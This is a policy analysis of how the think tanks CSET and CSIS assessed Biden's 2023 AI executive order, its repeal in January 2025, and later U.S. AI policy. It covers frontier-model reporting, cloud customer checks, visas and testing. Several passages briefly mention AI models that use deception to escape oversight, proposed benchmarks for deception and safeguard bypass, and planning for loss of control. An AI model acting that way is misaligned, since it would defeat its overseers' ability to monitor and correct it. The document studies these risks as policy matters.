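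Koslosky (2023), who compiled CSET's comment on proposed changes to the H-1B program, also wanted Congress to act. He asked it to exempt graduates of top American AI programs, as well as AI researchers and entrepreneurs, from the caps on H-1B visas and green cards. Alternatively, Congress could create new visa categories for AI or tie the caps to labor market needs. He also supported the proposed changes, especially one that would let a job qualify under a wider range of degree fields, because many AI specialists studied physics, philosophy or linguistics.

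According to the comment, companies with active AI programs hired more than 34,000 H-1B workers from 2015 to 2018 and did not pay them less than Americans. Koslosky took this as a sign that the companies could not fill the jobs at home. The pay comparison is good evidence that they were not hiring foreigners to save on wages, but weaker evidence of a shortage, since a company may have preferred the foreign candidate.

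CSET lists this comment under section 5.1 of the order. But Homeland Security had proposed the H-1B changes on 23 October 2023 (American Economic Association, 2023), a week before Biden signed the order, so CSET might well have written the comment even without the order.

### Competition and research

The CSIS assessment criticized the order's section on innovation for repeating the administration's "pet themes," such as helping small businesses and encouraging the Federal Trade Commission, without linking them to any specific action. This description is fair for the commission, an independent agency that the order could only encourage to act.

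It is less fair to the section as a whole, which required the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days. The resource gives researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. The foundation launched the pilot with ten federal agencies and 25 outside partners, according to *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), an assessment from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A full version would depend on Congress. A task force had recommended $2.6 billion over the first six years, but AIP noted that the bills then pending contained no money for it.

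CSET analyst Jack Corrigan said at a CSET event in January 2024 that companies had outspent the government on research by roughly four to one since the early 1980s, and that the gap was probably larger in AI. He thought the White House wanted to steer companies through competition policy, regulation and standards rather than take back control of innovation. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya (2024), reported his remarks.

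### Foreign customers of American clouds

A company can train a large model on computing power rented from a cloud provider. The order's reporting duty covered American developers, so a foreign developer that rented American machines would have escaped it. Section 4.2(c) addressed this gap by directing Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might help with malicious hacking.

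The order extended this to foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and rent it to their own customers. A reseller would have to report such training to its American supplier, which would pass the report to Commerce. Suppliers would have to cut off resellers that refused. Section 4.2(d) called for further rules on the providers, including identity checks on resellers' customers.

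CSET staff wrote that these provisions seemed more aggressive than many of the center's researchers had expected, particularly on reselling abroad, and might be "a tough pill to swallow for firms." A reseller in Singapore, for example, would have to collect identity details from its customers for the US government. Customers who objected could move to a provider with no American supplier.

BIS proposed the rule in January 2024. As JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains, each provider would need a written program for identifying its customers, similar to banks' "know your customer" checks. Providers would have to collect details including a customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses.

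Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), the CSET analysts who backed the identity checks but wanted to delay the reports on AI training, thought BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models more than their use. Criminals do not need to train a model, and some had already used Llama 2, which anyone can download, for hacking. The analysts also warned that the definition would cover most recent language models, because a model that can write code could help a hacker.

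Three months earlier, in a comment on a chip export rule, CSET (2024) had advised against stopping American cloud companies from serving Chinese customers. It thought few Chinese developers were using foreign clouds at scale, partly because Chinese law restricts the export of sensitive data. It argued that a ban would push those few toward non-American providers or Chinese chips, and that the United States would lose a source of information about Chinese AI.

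In the same filing, CSET called compute thresholds "imperfect" but "likely the best option" for identifying large models in the cloud. This seems more favorable than the staff post on Section 4, but the two dealt with different problems. The post was about which models are risky, whereas a cloud provider only has to identify large ones. A provider can measure how much computing a customer uses far more easily than it can tell what the customer is building.

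CSET also warned that too low a threshold would flag more models than anyone could review, and that a developer could split a training run among several providers so that none handled enough computing to have to report it.

### AI for cyber defense

Section 4.3 set up a pilot project in which the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security would look for AI tools that could find and help fix weaknesses in government software. CSET staff welcomed the project and expected both departments to learn a lot from it. They referred readers to four CSET reports on AI and cybersecurity from 2021 to 2023.

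The CSIS authors also approved of using AI to fix software, noting that it supported the goals of the National Cybersecurity Strategy. They were more skeptical of some other technical remedies in the order. The government had promoted privacy-preserving technologies since the Obama administration "with little success," and few people had adopted watermarks and similar tools against AI-enabled fraud.

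The pilot relied on finding software flaws automatically, an ability that the order elsewhere treated as a danger. Finding a flaw helps a system's owners if they can fix it before an attacker exploits it. Federal agencies often run old software that is slow to fix, so finding flaws faster would not have been enough to protect them.

Corrigan singled out a different part of section 4.3, on critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The Hoya quotes him as saying that it gave agencies a timeline for assessing AI's risks and a process for turning NIST's voluntary framework into binding regulation where necessary. The order set out no similar process for making a rule about a model after a worrying report under section 4.2.

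### The government's own use of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published draft guidance on agencies' use of AI two days after the signing. According to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, the draft would have required agencies to adopt minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

In CSET's comment, Baker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) called the proposed practices "an excellent starting point" and suggested many changes. Each agency was to appoint a chief AI officer, but the job looked too big for one person or a small team. CSET recommended that large agencies not give the job to someone who already held another major post, such as chief information officer. It also wanted these officers to have a say in spending, since an official with no control over budgets or approvals might be unable to stop a risky project.

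They asked agencies to decide what they needed before buying AI, and to write down the assumptions behind their data. For example, a health program might use past medical spending to estimate how much care people need. That works only if everyone seeks care at the same rate, and a system built on that data would underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

In the comment, Baker and colleagues also wanted agencies to decide in advance what would trigger a review or suspension of an AI system, and when to shut it down. They suggested standards for "override authority" when an AI failure causes unacceptable harm, modeled on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Among CSET's early filings, this comes closest to the order's concern with human control. But it deals with systems that malfunction while officials can still switch them off, whereas the order's definition was about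 models that use deception to escape oversight.

OMB issued the final guidance on 28 March 2024, according to its reply to the public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). That was the order's deadline, 150 days after the signing.

### The EU AI Act and the G7

The CSIS commentary gives more space to foreign rules than to visas or red-teaming. When it appeared, European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. The act bans a few uses, places heavy duties on others, such as hiring, and leaves most alone. The three authors thought Biden's order "all but assures" that the United States would not adopt this system of risk categories unless Congress departed sharply from the order's principles.

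They did not expect a serious clash, however. They thought the order and the act were more compatible than American and European privacy policies, and noted that the order's language on privacy, civil rights and workers' rights was consistent with Europe's approach. They were right that the United States would not copy the classification. But their comparison leaves out the largest models, where the two systems turned out to be most alike because both the order and the final act used a compute threshold.

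The CSIS commentary described the G7's principles and code of conduct as narrower than the order, since they mainly covered advanced foundation models and generative AI. It considered it important that the G7 planned to keep updating the documents as the technology changed. Biden's order similarly required Commerce to revise the order's thresholds regularly, but the commentary does not mention this.

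The authors thought that harmonizing American guidelines with those of other countries might be one of the administration's most important tasks. For example, Feldgoise and Dohmen feared that if the cloud rule required only American providers to report on AI training, developers would switch to foreign providers, and allies would resent having information about their companies' models sent to the US government.

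### Deadlines, money and staff

CSET staff called the order's timelines "really aggressive" and wrote that "if any of it gets done, it will be an accomplishment." They were most concerned about NIST, a "small and mighty" agency named in at least six provisions, and thought it would probably need more people and money. The order gave NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, dozens of tasks but, AIP reported, promised no additional funding.

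The CSIS authors shared this concern. They blamed Congress for not legislating, which left "understaffed" agencies to carry out the administration's plans, and described the order as "a kind of workplan as much as a rule." In the comment to OMB, Baker and colleagues expected agencies to meet the deadlines by taking money from existing work, and suggested helping them reassign their current contractors.

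In the first three months the agencies did better than CSET staff had feared. On 29 January 2024, senior officials said that their agencies had completed every action due within 90 days (Axios, 2024). The claim comes from a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Two days later CSET held a discussion of what the government had accomplished and what remained (CSET, *AI Executive Order Report Card*, 2024). Koslosky said there that no task was overdue. Stanford's researchers later looked for public evidence of the work and could confirm only part of the official claim.

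| Source of the count | Tasks counted | Done | In progress | Could not judge or verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Stanford HAI | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Koslosky, at CSET's review | 38 | 11 | 25, none yet due | 2 |

The White House and Stanford figures cover requirements due within 90 days, while Koslosky's include many with later deadlines. His 11 completed tasks may not be the same ones Stanford counted, because the two trackers divided the order differently. On the strictest count, agencies had verifiably finished about half of the 90-day requirements on time and made progress on most of the rest. Another 48 deadlines fell in the following 90 days.

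The reporting duty was especially hard for outsiders to check. The White House listed it as implemented, but Stanford HAI's tracker marked it "in progress" because Commerce had not revealed which companies had to comply. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced that companies must share safety data, but she did not mention computing clusters. The researchers accepted that some secrecy was reasonable. But nobody outside government could verify the reports on frontier models, while anyone could visit the research computing pilot's website to confirm that it had launched.

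At CSET's review, Heather Frase said that many of the order's instructions required agencies to make plans or write guidance, and that the "big thing" they needed to put those plans into practice was funding. Koslosky thought the order also failed to define the AI talent that agencies were supposed to hire, especially in nontechnical jobs. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still lack the staff to carry out its new guidance.

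CSET's tracker data end in May 2024, before NIST's red-teaming guidance was due and before BIS proposed its reporting rule, so they cannot show how the frontier-safety provisions fared.

### Which subjects CSET wrote to agencies about

The tracker page lists three formal comments from CSET but omits at least three other filings from the same period. Only one of the listed comments, to NIST, deals with testing. This suggests that visas and government use mattered more to CSET, though the omitted filings might not show the same pattern.

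| Date | Recipient | Subject | Link to the frontier-safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | OMB | Government use of AI | None direct |
| 22 December 2023 | Homeland Security | Visas | None |
| 17 January 2024 | BIS | Chip exports and cloud customers | Assesses compute thresholds |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST | Testing and standards | Advises on red-teaming |
| 29 April 2024 | BIS | Cloud customers | Assesses compute thresholds |
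| 16 July 2024 | Commerce | Open government data | None apparent |

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) wrote the July filing, which responded to a Commerce request on AI and government data and may have had little to do with the order. With these additions, three of the six filings touch on the frontier-safety provisions. None discusses American developers' duty to report to the government, and the January filing was formally about export controls.

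The number of filings depends partly on what agencies chose to ask about. CSET had few chances to comment on dual-use foundation models before BIS proposed its reporting rule. One came in February 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, issued *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a request for comment on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. CSET does not appear to have responded.

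The count also leaves out work that reached officials in other ways. When the American Council on Education (2024), which represents colleges, answered the Labor Department's request on Schedule A, it cited CSET research on how fast China was producing doctorates in science and engineering. CSET does not seem to have filed its own comment.

The CSET post on Section 4 lists six observations, and the longest is about the compute threshold and the office that would receive the reports. The CSIS commentary covers red-teaming and reporting in one of its 11 paragraphs, and visas in two sentences. The length of these passages does not measure how much thought people gave to each subject.

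## The January 2025 repeal and what the centers proposed afterward

The order's future was already in doubt when CSET filed its comment on government data on 16 July 2024. A day earlier, delegates at the Republican National Convention had adopted a platform that promised to repeal the order.

### From a campaign pledge to two executive orders

Trump began to signal on the campaign trail that he would cancel the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party's executive committee approved the party's 2024 platform on 8 July (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). In the platform, Republicans called the order "dangerous" and complained that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (quoted in Defense One, 2024).

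The complaint about innovation applies to the frontier-safety provisions, but the complaint about left-wing ideas hardly does, because a duty to report training runs and test results favors neither party's opinions. *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, criticized government scrutiny of AI companies in the summer of 2024. He worried that "onerous regulations" would hold Americans back while China moved ahead. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale, thought the order was too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and said he strongly agreed with parts of it.

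Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order is 59th on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism," but gave no reason related to AI.

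Trump gave his reasons three days later, when he signed a second order. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI." The reporting requirement hardly seems onerous, since BIS had expected its proposed rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 wealthy companies. A better argument for the repeal is that reporting might have led to heavier requirements. CSET staff had also seen reporting as a possible first step toward regulation, but they did not object to it for that reason.

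The second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Trump told three senior aides to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with that policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed until they had done so. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda, and the president's advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

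The order contains no replacement for the reporting duty. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Gastfriend, who directed the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

Biden's order was revoked by the order of 20 January, not the one of 23 January. The 23 January order already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110," and Trump told the Speaker of the House in a March letter, printed as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that the 20 January order had revoked it. The reporting duty therefore ended on 20 January, before the White House had explained its objections to it. The administration has also attributed the revocation to the 23 January order, first in the fact sheet and then in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump signed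 that December.

### What ended and what outlasted the order

Until that Monday, developers of the most powerful models still had to share details of them with the government, according to the Associated Press. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) explains that the revocation halted that requirement immediately. The revocation also removed one of the two legal bases the Bureau of Industry and Security had relied on for the proposed quarterly reports, leaving only the Defense Production Act.

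Trump's order of 20 January includes a standard clause that leaves agencies' statutory powers intact, so this president or a later one could have the Bureau of Industry and Security survey AI developers again without a new law. Another survey would revive the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act covers safety tests.

Most of Biden's order was less vulnerable to repeal because it had told agencies to produce studies and documents, and they had done so. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press that the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Shaundra Watson of the trade group Business Software Alliance expected finished reports and recommendations to stay in place unless agencies replaced them, according to the privacy association IAPP. Gastfriend said agencies had frozen their unfinished work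 on AI policy within days.

The repeal hurt the frontier-safety provisions more than almost anything else in the order because reporting duties are useful only while companies keep reporting. Officials can't learn about next year's model from last year's report on a training run, whereas a study of AI in education is still useful after the repeal.

After the repeal, companies could still use the unfinished second draft of NIST's guidance on red-teaming, but they no longer had to send anyone the results of the tests it recommended.

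The U.S. AI Safety Institute also survived. Biden's officials set it up after the order, but the order did not create it, so the repeal did not close it. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), a short note for the legal site Lawfare, said the repeal reversed the infrastructure for testing frontier models. That was true of the reporting of test results to Commerce, but too strong for the institute, which continued its work and later became CAISI.

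The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the fate of the two budget-office memoranda was uncertain. One, from March 2024, set rules for agencies that use AI, and the other, from October 2024, covered how they buy it. The budget office replaced both in early April 2025, according to the law and policy site Just Security, roughly ten days after the deadline.

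Trump had used emergency powers in January 2021 to order identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so that part of the proposed rules for cloud companies still had a presidential order behind it after the repeal of Biden's order. The duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models came from Biden's order alone. Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, and Trump reported in his March letter that this emergency remained in effect.

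| Part of Biden's AI policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large models and computing clusters | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| BIS's proposed quarterly reports | Never took effect |
| NIST's guidance on misuse and red-teaming | Second draft issued; no final version seems to exist |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued, later as CAISI |
| Budget-office memoranda on using and buying AI | Replaced in April 2025 |
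| Finished studies and reports | Remained available |

Trump initially kept some of Biden's AI policy, leaving in place two orders from Biden's last weeks, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity. When asked about the data center order, he did not seem to know it but said it sounded like "something that I would like."

### CSIS's warning about Congress

In 2023 Lewis, Benson and Frank called Congress the biggest obstacle to making AI safer. They were concerned that an executive order could do little without new legislation, especially on privacy. The repeal also supports their conclusion, because it showed how easily the next president could cancel the order, a risk they had not discussed.

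A statute would have been much harder to remove. Trump revoked Biden's order with one line in a list, but repealing a statute would have required majorities in both houses, and in practice probably 60 votes in the Senate. A hostile administration can still fail to enforce a law or to fund the office that enforces it. But companies would have remained under a legal duty, and the next administration could have resumed enforcement without starting again.

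The CSIS commentary ends by arguing that American regulation of AI needs "durable buy-in from both the private sector and international partners." It says this would be difficult to achieve and that the risks of failure would be high. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called the order "another critical step forward," which was some evidence of support from companies. But the Associated Press found that by January 2025, Silicon Valley leaders who had worked with Biden had embraced Trump and hoped to steer him toward fewer restrictions.

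The companies' support for the order did not last, at least in public, but it is less clear that this caused the repeal. Wang, who had come to Washington for the inauguration, seemed to have no strong feelings about the order, and his answer is weak evidence that the industry as a whole had demanded its repeal. Foreign governments had even less influence on the repeal.

The order lacked Republican support, which the CSIS authors did not include in their call for buy-in. There was some reason to hope for it. Givens argued that Biden had built on themes from Trump's first term. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* notes, for example, that Trump's two earlier AI orders had directed NIST to lead on technical standards and had promoted "trustworthy" AI in government. The CSIS authors thought Biden's order revived rulemaking that had lagged since Trump's order of February 2019.

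That common ground did not include the frontier-safety provisions. Neither of Trump's earlier orders had required private developers to report their models, and in 2019 and 2020 there was little reason to consider it. A bipartisan law on standards or federal use of AI might therefore have passed without a reporting requirement.

### The first reactions

CSIS's first response to the repeal seems to have come on its podcast. Gregory Allen, who directed the Wadhwani AI Center and hosted the show with Andrew Schwartz, had already considered what a second Trump term might bring. His discussion of safety in *Predicting AI Policy in the Second Trump Administration* lasted just under four minutes and came between segments on national security and export controls.

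A week before the inauguration, he and Schwartz recorded two "emergency" episodes in two days. CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) covered Biden's new rules on chip exports on the day they came out. CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025) followed on 14 January and covered the order on data centers.

The hosts did not discuss the repeal until a longer episode on 27 January, *Week 1 of the Trump administration, AGI timelines, and DeepSeek* (2025). They spent almost nine of its 81 minutes on the repeal and nearly six more on the order of 23 January. Most of the rest was an interview with Lennart Heim, by then at the RAND Corporation, who had co-written the defense of compute thresholds discussed earlier. The interview's listed topics were a $500 billion data-center venture, how company chiefs talk about human-level AI, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which took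 up about 29 minutes.

The airtime each subject got in the episode is weak evidence that CSIS cared more about chips and data centers than about the reporting duty. Trump had promised the repeal for more than a year, and it took one line, whereas the export rules were new and complicated. Airtime also measures only attention. The episode's published description lists its subjects but contains no verdict on them, so it doesn't show whether CSIS defended the duty or welcomed its repeal.

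CSET does not appear to have published a separate response to the repeal, but others commented quickly. Frazier's note appeared the next morning, and Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office under Biden, called the action a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement."

CSET's researchers were working on related subjects. In the weeks around the repeal, CSET promoted an op-ed by Mia Hoffmann, Mina Narayanan and Owen Daniels on the upcoming AI summit in Paris, and a report on how researchers test the explainability of AI systems. Its staff also wrote the post on red-teaming that did not mention the end of mandatory disclosure.

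Another CSET report from this period covers what companies should have to disclose. It identifies the facts about an AI incident that a mandatory reporting system should record, and builds on a March 2024 paper that argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. CSET was still designing mandatory reporting just as the government abandoned its only version for frontier models, though CSET's design covered incidents rather than models still in development.

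CSET had also recommended introducing such a system cautiously. Agencies that already manage risk, such as those for aviation, consumer finance and securities, would first build a common data format and a submission portal, then test both before requiring reports for "systems of concern."

### What CSET proposed for the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the action plan should contain. CSET and CNAS were among the respondents, according to a review by Just Security. CSIS is not on the review's list of respondents, but the list is partial, so CSIS may also have responded.

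CSET's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) is the best evidence of what the center wanted after the repeal. It credits the whole staff, and Dewey Murdick, still the director, was one of its reviewers. Unlike the blog post on Section 4, it has no disclaimer that the views are solely the writers' own.

The recommendation closest to Biden's reporting duty is a set of programs to collect information from AI companies about how they develop their models. CSET suggested four kinds of information:

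- the procedures and environments a company uses in training;
- unexpected or worrying abilities it finds in a new model;
- the document, sometimes called a constitution, that sets out how the company wants the model to behave;
- the company's evaluations of the model.

CSET wanted officials to be able to react quickly if AI capabilities improved suddenly. It argued that a few companies then held the most important information about those capabilities.

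This overlaps with section 4.2 on training and test results, but goes further on unexpected abilities, which a company can discover at any size of model, and on the behavior the developer intended. An official with both kinds of information can compare them and ask why a model does things its developer did not intend. But CSET's list omits advance notice of a planned training run, ownership of model weights and the location of computing clusters, all of which Biden's order had required. It also has no compute threshold, so it is unclear which companies would take part.

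CSET also did not name a law that would compel companies to answer, or a penalty for refusing, so it is unclear whether the proposal was for a mandatory or a voluntary program. A voluntary program could start sooner and avoid the dispute over the Defense Production Act, but a company that had found something alarming could decline to take part.

CSET staff had asked in 2023 who should read reports about dangerous abilities. CSET later proposed that the Commerce Department receive the reports, sort them and pass them on when they concerned cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reports would support classified testing under a 2024 agreement between Commerce and the Energy Department. This arrangement is more practical than the one in Biden's order because the Energy Department already has the people and equipment to judge nuclear risks, so Commerce would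 not have to rely on staff who normally survey factories.

The submission also discusses human control of AI, which CSET had not addressed earlier. CSET recommended that the Department of Homeland Security work with AI companies to prepare for emergencies that could result from misuse of an AI system or loss of control over one. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop benchmarks for a model's capacity to deceive, its resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and its usefulness to someone making weapons.

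These two proposals are brief, and CSET did not say what an emergency plan would contain. A plan for loss of control would need warning signs, and reports of unexpected abilities are an obvious source of them.

CSET put the reporting programs and the emergency planning in its section on competition with China, in a part on improving the government's information about AI. It presented them as ways to avoid technological surprise, alongside a call for far more intelligence-gathering from open sources. The separate section on reducing risk covers incidents, biology, whistleblowers and testing.

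BIS had done something similar in 2024, when it justified reports on safety tests as a study of the defense industry. Both measures could serve safety and national security at once, and both documents emphasized security for readers who cared about it most. An official who wants to know whether a new model can break into a power station's computers needs the same test result whether the request is labeled safety or security, so it is hard to say that CSET defended only one of them.

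The frontier proposals are much harder to notice in CSET's shorter public summary. It lists 12 recommendations, including testing advanced systems and protecting whistleblowers, but reduces the reporting programs to a phrase about better cooperation with the private sector and omits preparing for loss of control.

#### Reports that CSET did want to require

CSET was firmer about systems already in use. It recommended requiring federal agencies to report failures of AI in sensitive work, such as providing public services or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. A company that sold such a system to an agency would have to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

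In industries such as health care, transportation, finance and power, the agency in charge would set up mandatory and voluntary reporting, define what counted as an incident, and have the power to investigate. This suits harms that differ by industry, but a general-purpose model could cause harm in several industries at once, and no single agency would see the whole pattern.

CSET also wanted the government to set testing requirements for the AI models it buys. Agencies could require sellers to report benchmark scores or the results of red-teaming for a particular setting, and could set a minimum score. Unlike Biden's order, a purchasing rule lets officials turn down a model that tests badly. Developers could avoid these requirements by not selling to the government, though few large ones would want to give up that market.

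| CSET's proposal in 2025 | Who would report | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Information on how companies develop models | AI developers | CSET named no legal power or penalty |
| Incidents in sensitive federal uses | Agencies and their suppliers | Yes |
| Incidents in high-risk industries | Organizations in each industry | Partly |
| Test results before a federal purchase | Suppliers | Yes, as a condition of sale |
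| Dangerous practices inside companies | Employees | No, but with protection from retaliation |

The proposal for employees included a hotline. CSET said they might report, for example, that a company had failed to disclose a system's ability to threaten national security. Such a failure is easiest to identify if the company has a duty to disclose, or has at least publicly promised to. Without either, an employee could still warn officials about the ability itself.

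#### Testing, open models and biology

CSET wanted Trump to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which his officials could have closed. It argued that the institute should lead the science of evaluation and write standards for training, security, risk assessment, and pre-release safety tests by both developers and outsiders. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would add their own expertise. CSET pointed out that companies' published safety frameworks often lacked detail and that competition could lead them to weaken or abandon the frameworks.

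Standards of this kind are usually voluntary, and CSET relied mostly on federal purchasing to spread them. It did not ask for a law requiring every developer to follow them. So a company with no government customers could ignore a standard, just as it could ignore its own framework, to avoid being slowed down while a competitor moves ahead.

CSET was closer to the administration on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It said the government should not discourage American companies from releasing them unless a model exceeded a clear, measurable threshold of risk. It advised officials setting that threshold to count only the danger a model adds to what people can already do, and not to give too much weight to hypothetical risks. CSET thought open models helped smaller companies compete and gave the United States influence in countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese ones.

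CSET had in mind a threshold based on risk, which its staff had preferred in 2023 to one based on compute. But if nobody can yet measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, it will be hard to show that the model has crossed the threshold, and the model would remain open by default. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public, so CSET's proposals for better evaluation would have to be carried out early to make the policy on open models safe.

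CSET discussed biological risks in more detail than any other danger. It recommended that agencies define which AI abilities are worrying and describe the likely threats from different combinations of users and tools. It referred agencies to an appendix in NIST's draft on misuse, which suggests that CSET still considered the draft useful after Trump revoked the order that had led to it. CSET also asked that future policies state clearly whether they cover models trained only on biological or chemical data, which Biden's order had left unclear.

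CSET listed safeguards for such models, including filtering their training data, controlling access and testing them before release. But it warned that a strategy aimed only at AI would fail, because an attacker also needs materials and skills that AI cannot supply.

#### What CSET left out

The submission does not mention Biden's order or ask Trump to restore any part of it. That omission alone is weak evidence of what CSET staff thought of the repeal. They were advising an administration that had just condemned the order, and naming it would have been a poor way to win support for its ideas.

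CSET's recommendations on talent seem similarly cautious. In 2023 it had argued for more visas. In 2025 it recommended apprenticeships, money for community colleges, and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government, but it did not mention visas. Its researchers presumably still believed that foreign experts were useful, so both omissions were probably because CSET chose requests the new administration might grant.

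Much of the document would have suited either president. CSET wanted BIS to work through likely scenarios before adding export controls and to check afterward whether the controls had slowed China down. It asked antitrust officials to watch mergers and partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It also asked cloud providers to stop charging customers heavily for moving their data elsewhere. These recommendations take up more space than the reporting programs do.

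### The July 2025 plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan did not bring back compulsory reports from developers. It called for CAISI to test leading models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also encouraged open models and more work on evaluation, both of which CSET and many others had recommended.

At CSET, Kinoshita and Hoffmann (2025), in *The Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, turned the plan into a table of tasks and the agencies responsible for them, as CSET had done with Biden's order. They explain that researchers had picked out critical provisions and listed questions for further study. The table helps people follow the work, but it is a description and takes no position on whether developers should report. (They date the plan to 31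 July, which must be a slip, since CSIS held a public event about it on the 30th.)

That event was CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). Kratsios ran the White House science office, which had gathered the public's advice on the plan. John Hamre, the president of CSIS, warmly welcomed him back to government. Inviting an official to explain a policy is not an endorsement of it, and CSIS had given Senator Schumer, a Democrat, the same opportunity in 2023. We can't infer CSIS's view of frontier-model reporting from Hamre's warmth, which reflects the center's relations with the administration.

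In a November 2025 report, CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation but complained that it remained a "high-level blueprint" with open questions about how agencies would carry it out and under what authority. CNAS wanted CAISI to become the government's center of technical expertise on AI, lead the agencies' work on AI risks and receive enough money to do so. CSET had asked for much of this in March, when CAISI still had its old name.

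### CSIS and federal oversight since the plan

In December 2025, with no federal AI law in place, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. By then, California had passed its own rules for frontier models, as had New York's legislature. In an episode of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*, the hosts compared the order with an earlier draft and discussed the legal and political challenges it was likely to face.

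Trump faced the same limit on executive orders that Lewis, Benson and Frank had described in 2023. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, but not a state's statute. Trump therefore needed Congress for the national framework he wanted, just as Biden had needed it for a lasting safety rule.

In March 2026 the administration proposed a framework for such legislation. The 24 March podcast episode covered it for more than half an hour, including the reactions of experts and policymakers. Allen announced in April that he was leaving CSIS, and Aalok Mehta, the new director of the Wadhwani AI Center, took over as host.

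Mehta's first episode, in May, covered an order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had just postponed. After Trump signed it on 2 June, CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* returned to the subject for about 13 minutes. The order gave the government early access to some frontier models through a voluntary framework. CSIS called it "Mythos-inspired," after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

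The 11 June episode also discussed a draft federal AI law by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. This bipartisan bill is closer to what Lewis, Benson and Frank had found lacking in 2023 than any executive order by Biden or Trump could be. In its published summaries, CSIS presents the framework, the June order and the draft law as subjects for discussion and does not endorse mandatory reporting or voluntary testing.

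The nine episodes CSIS released between 6 March and 11 June 2026 show how AI safety competed with other work. Three dealt mainly with war or the Pentagon and three with federal AI policy, though the policy episodes also covered chip smuggling and a papal encyclical. In another, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind discussed technical standards, including how they relate to regulation such as the EU's AI Act. The remaining two covered the government's shortage of technical talent and the change of host.
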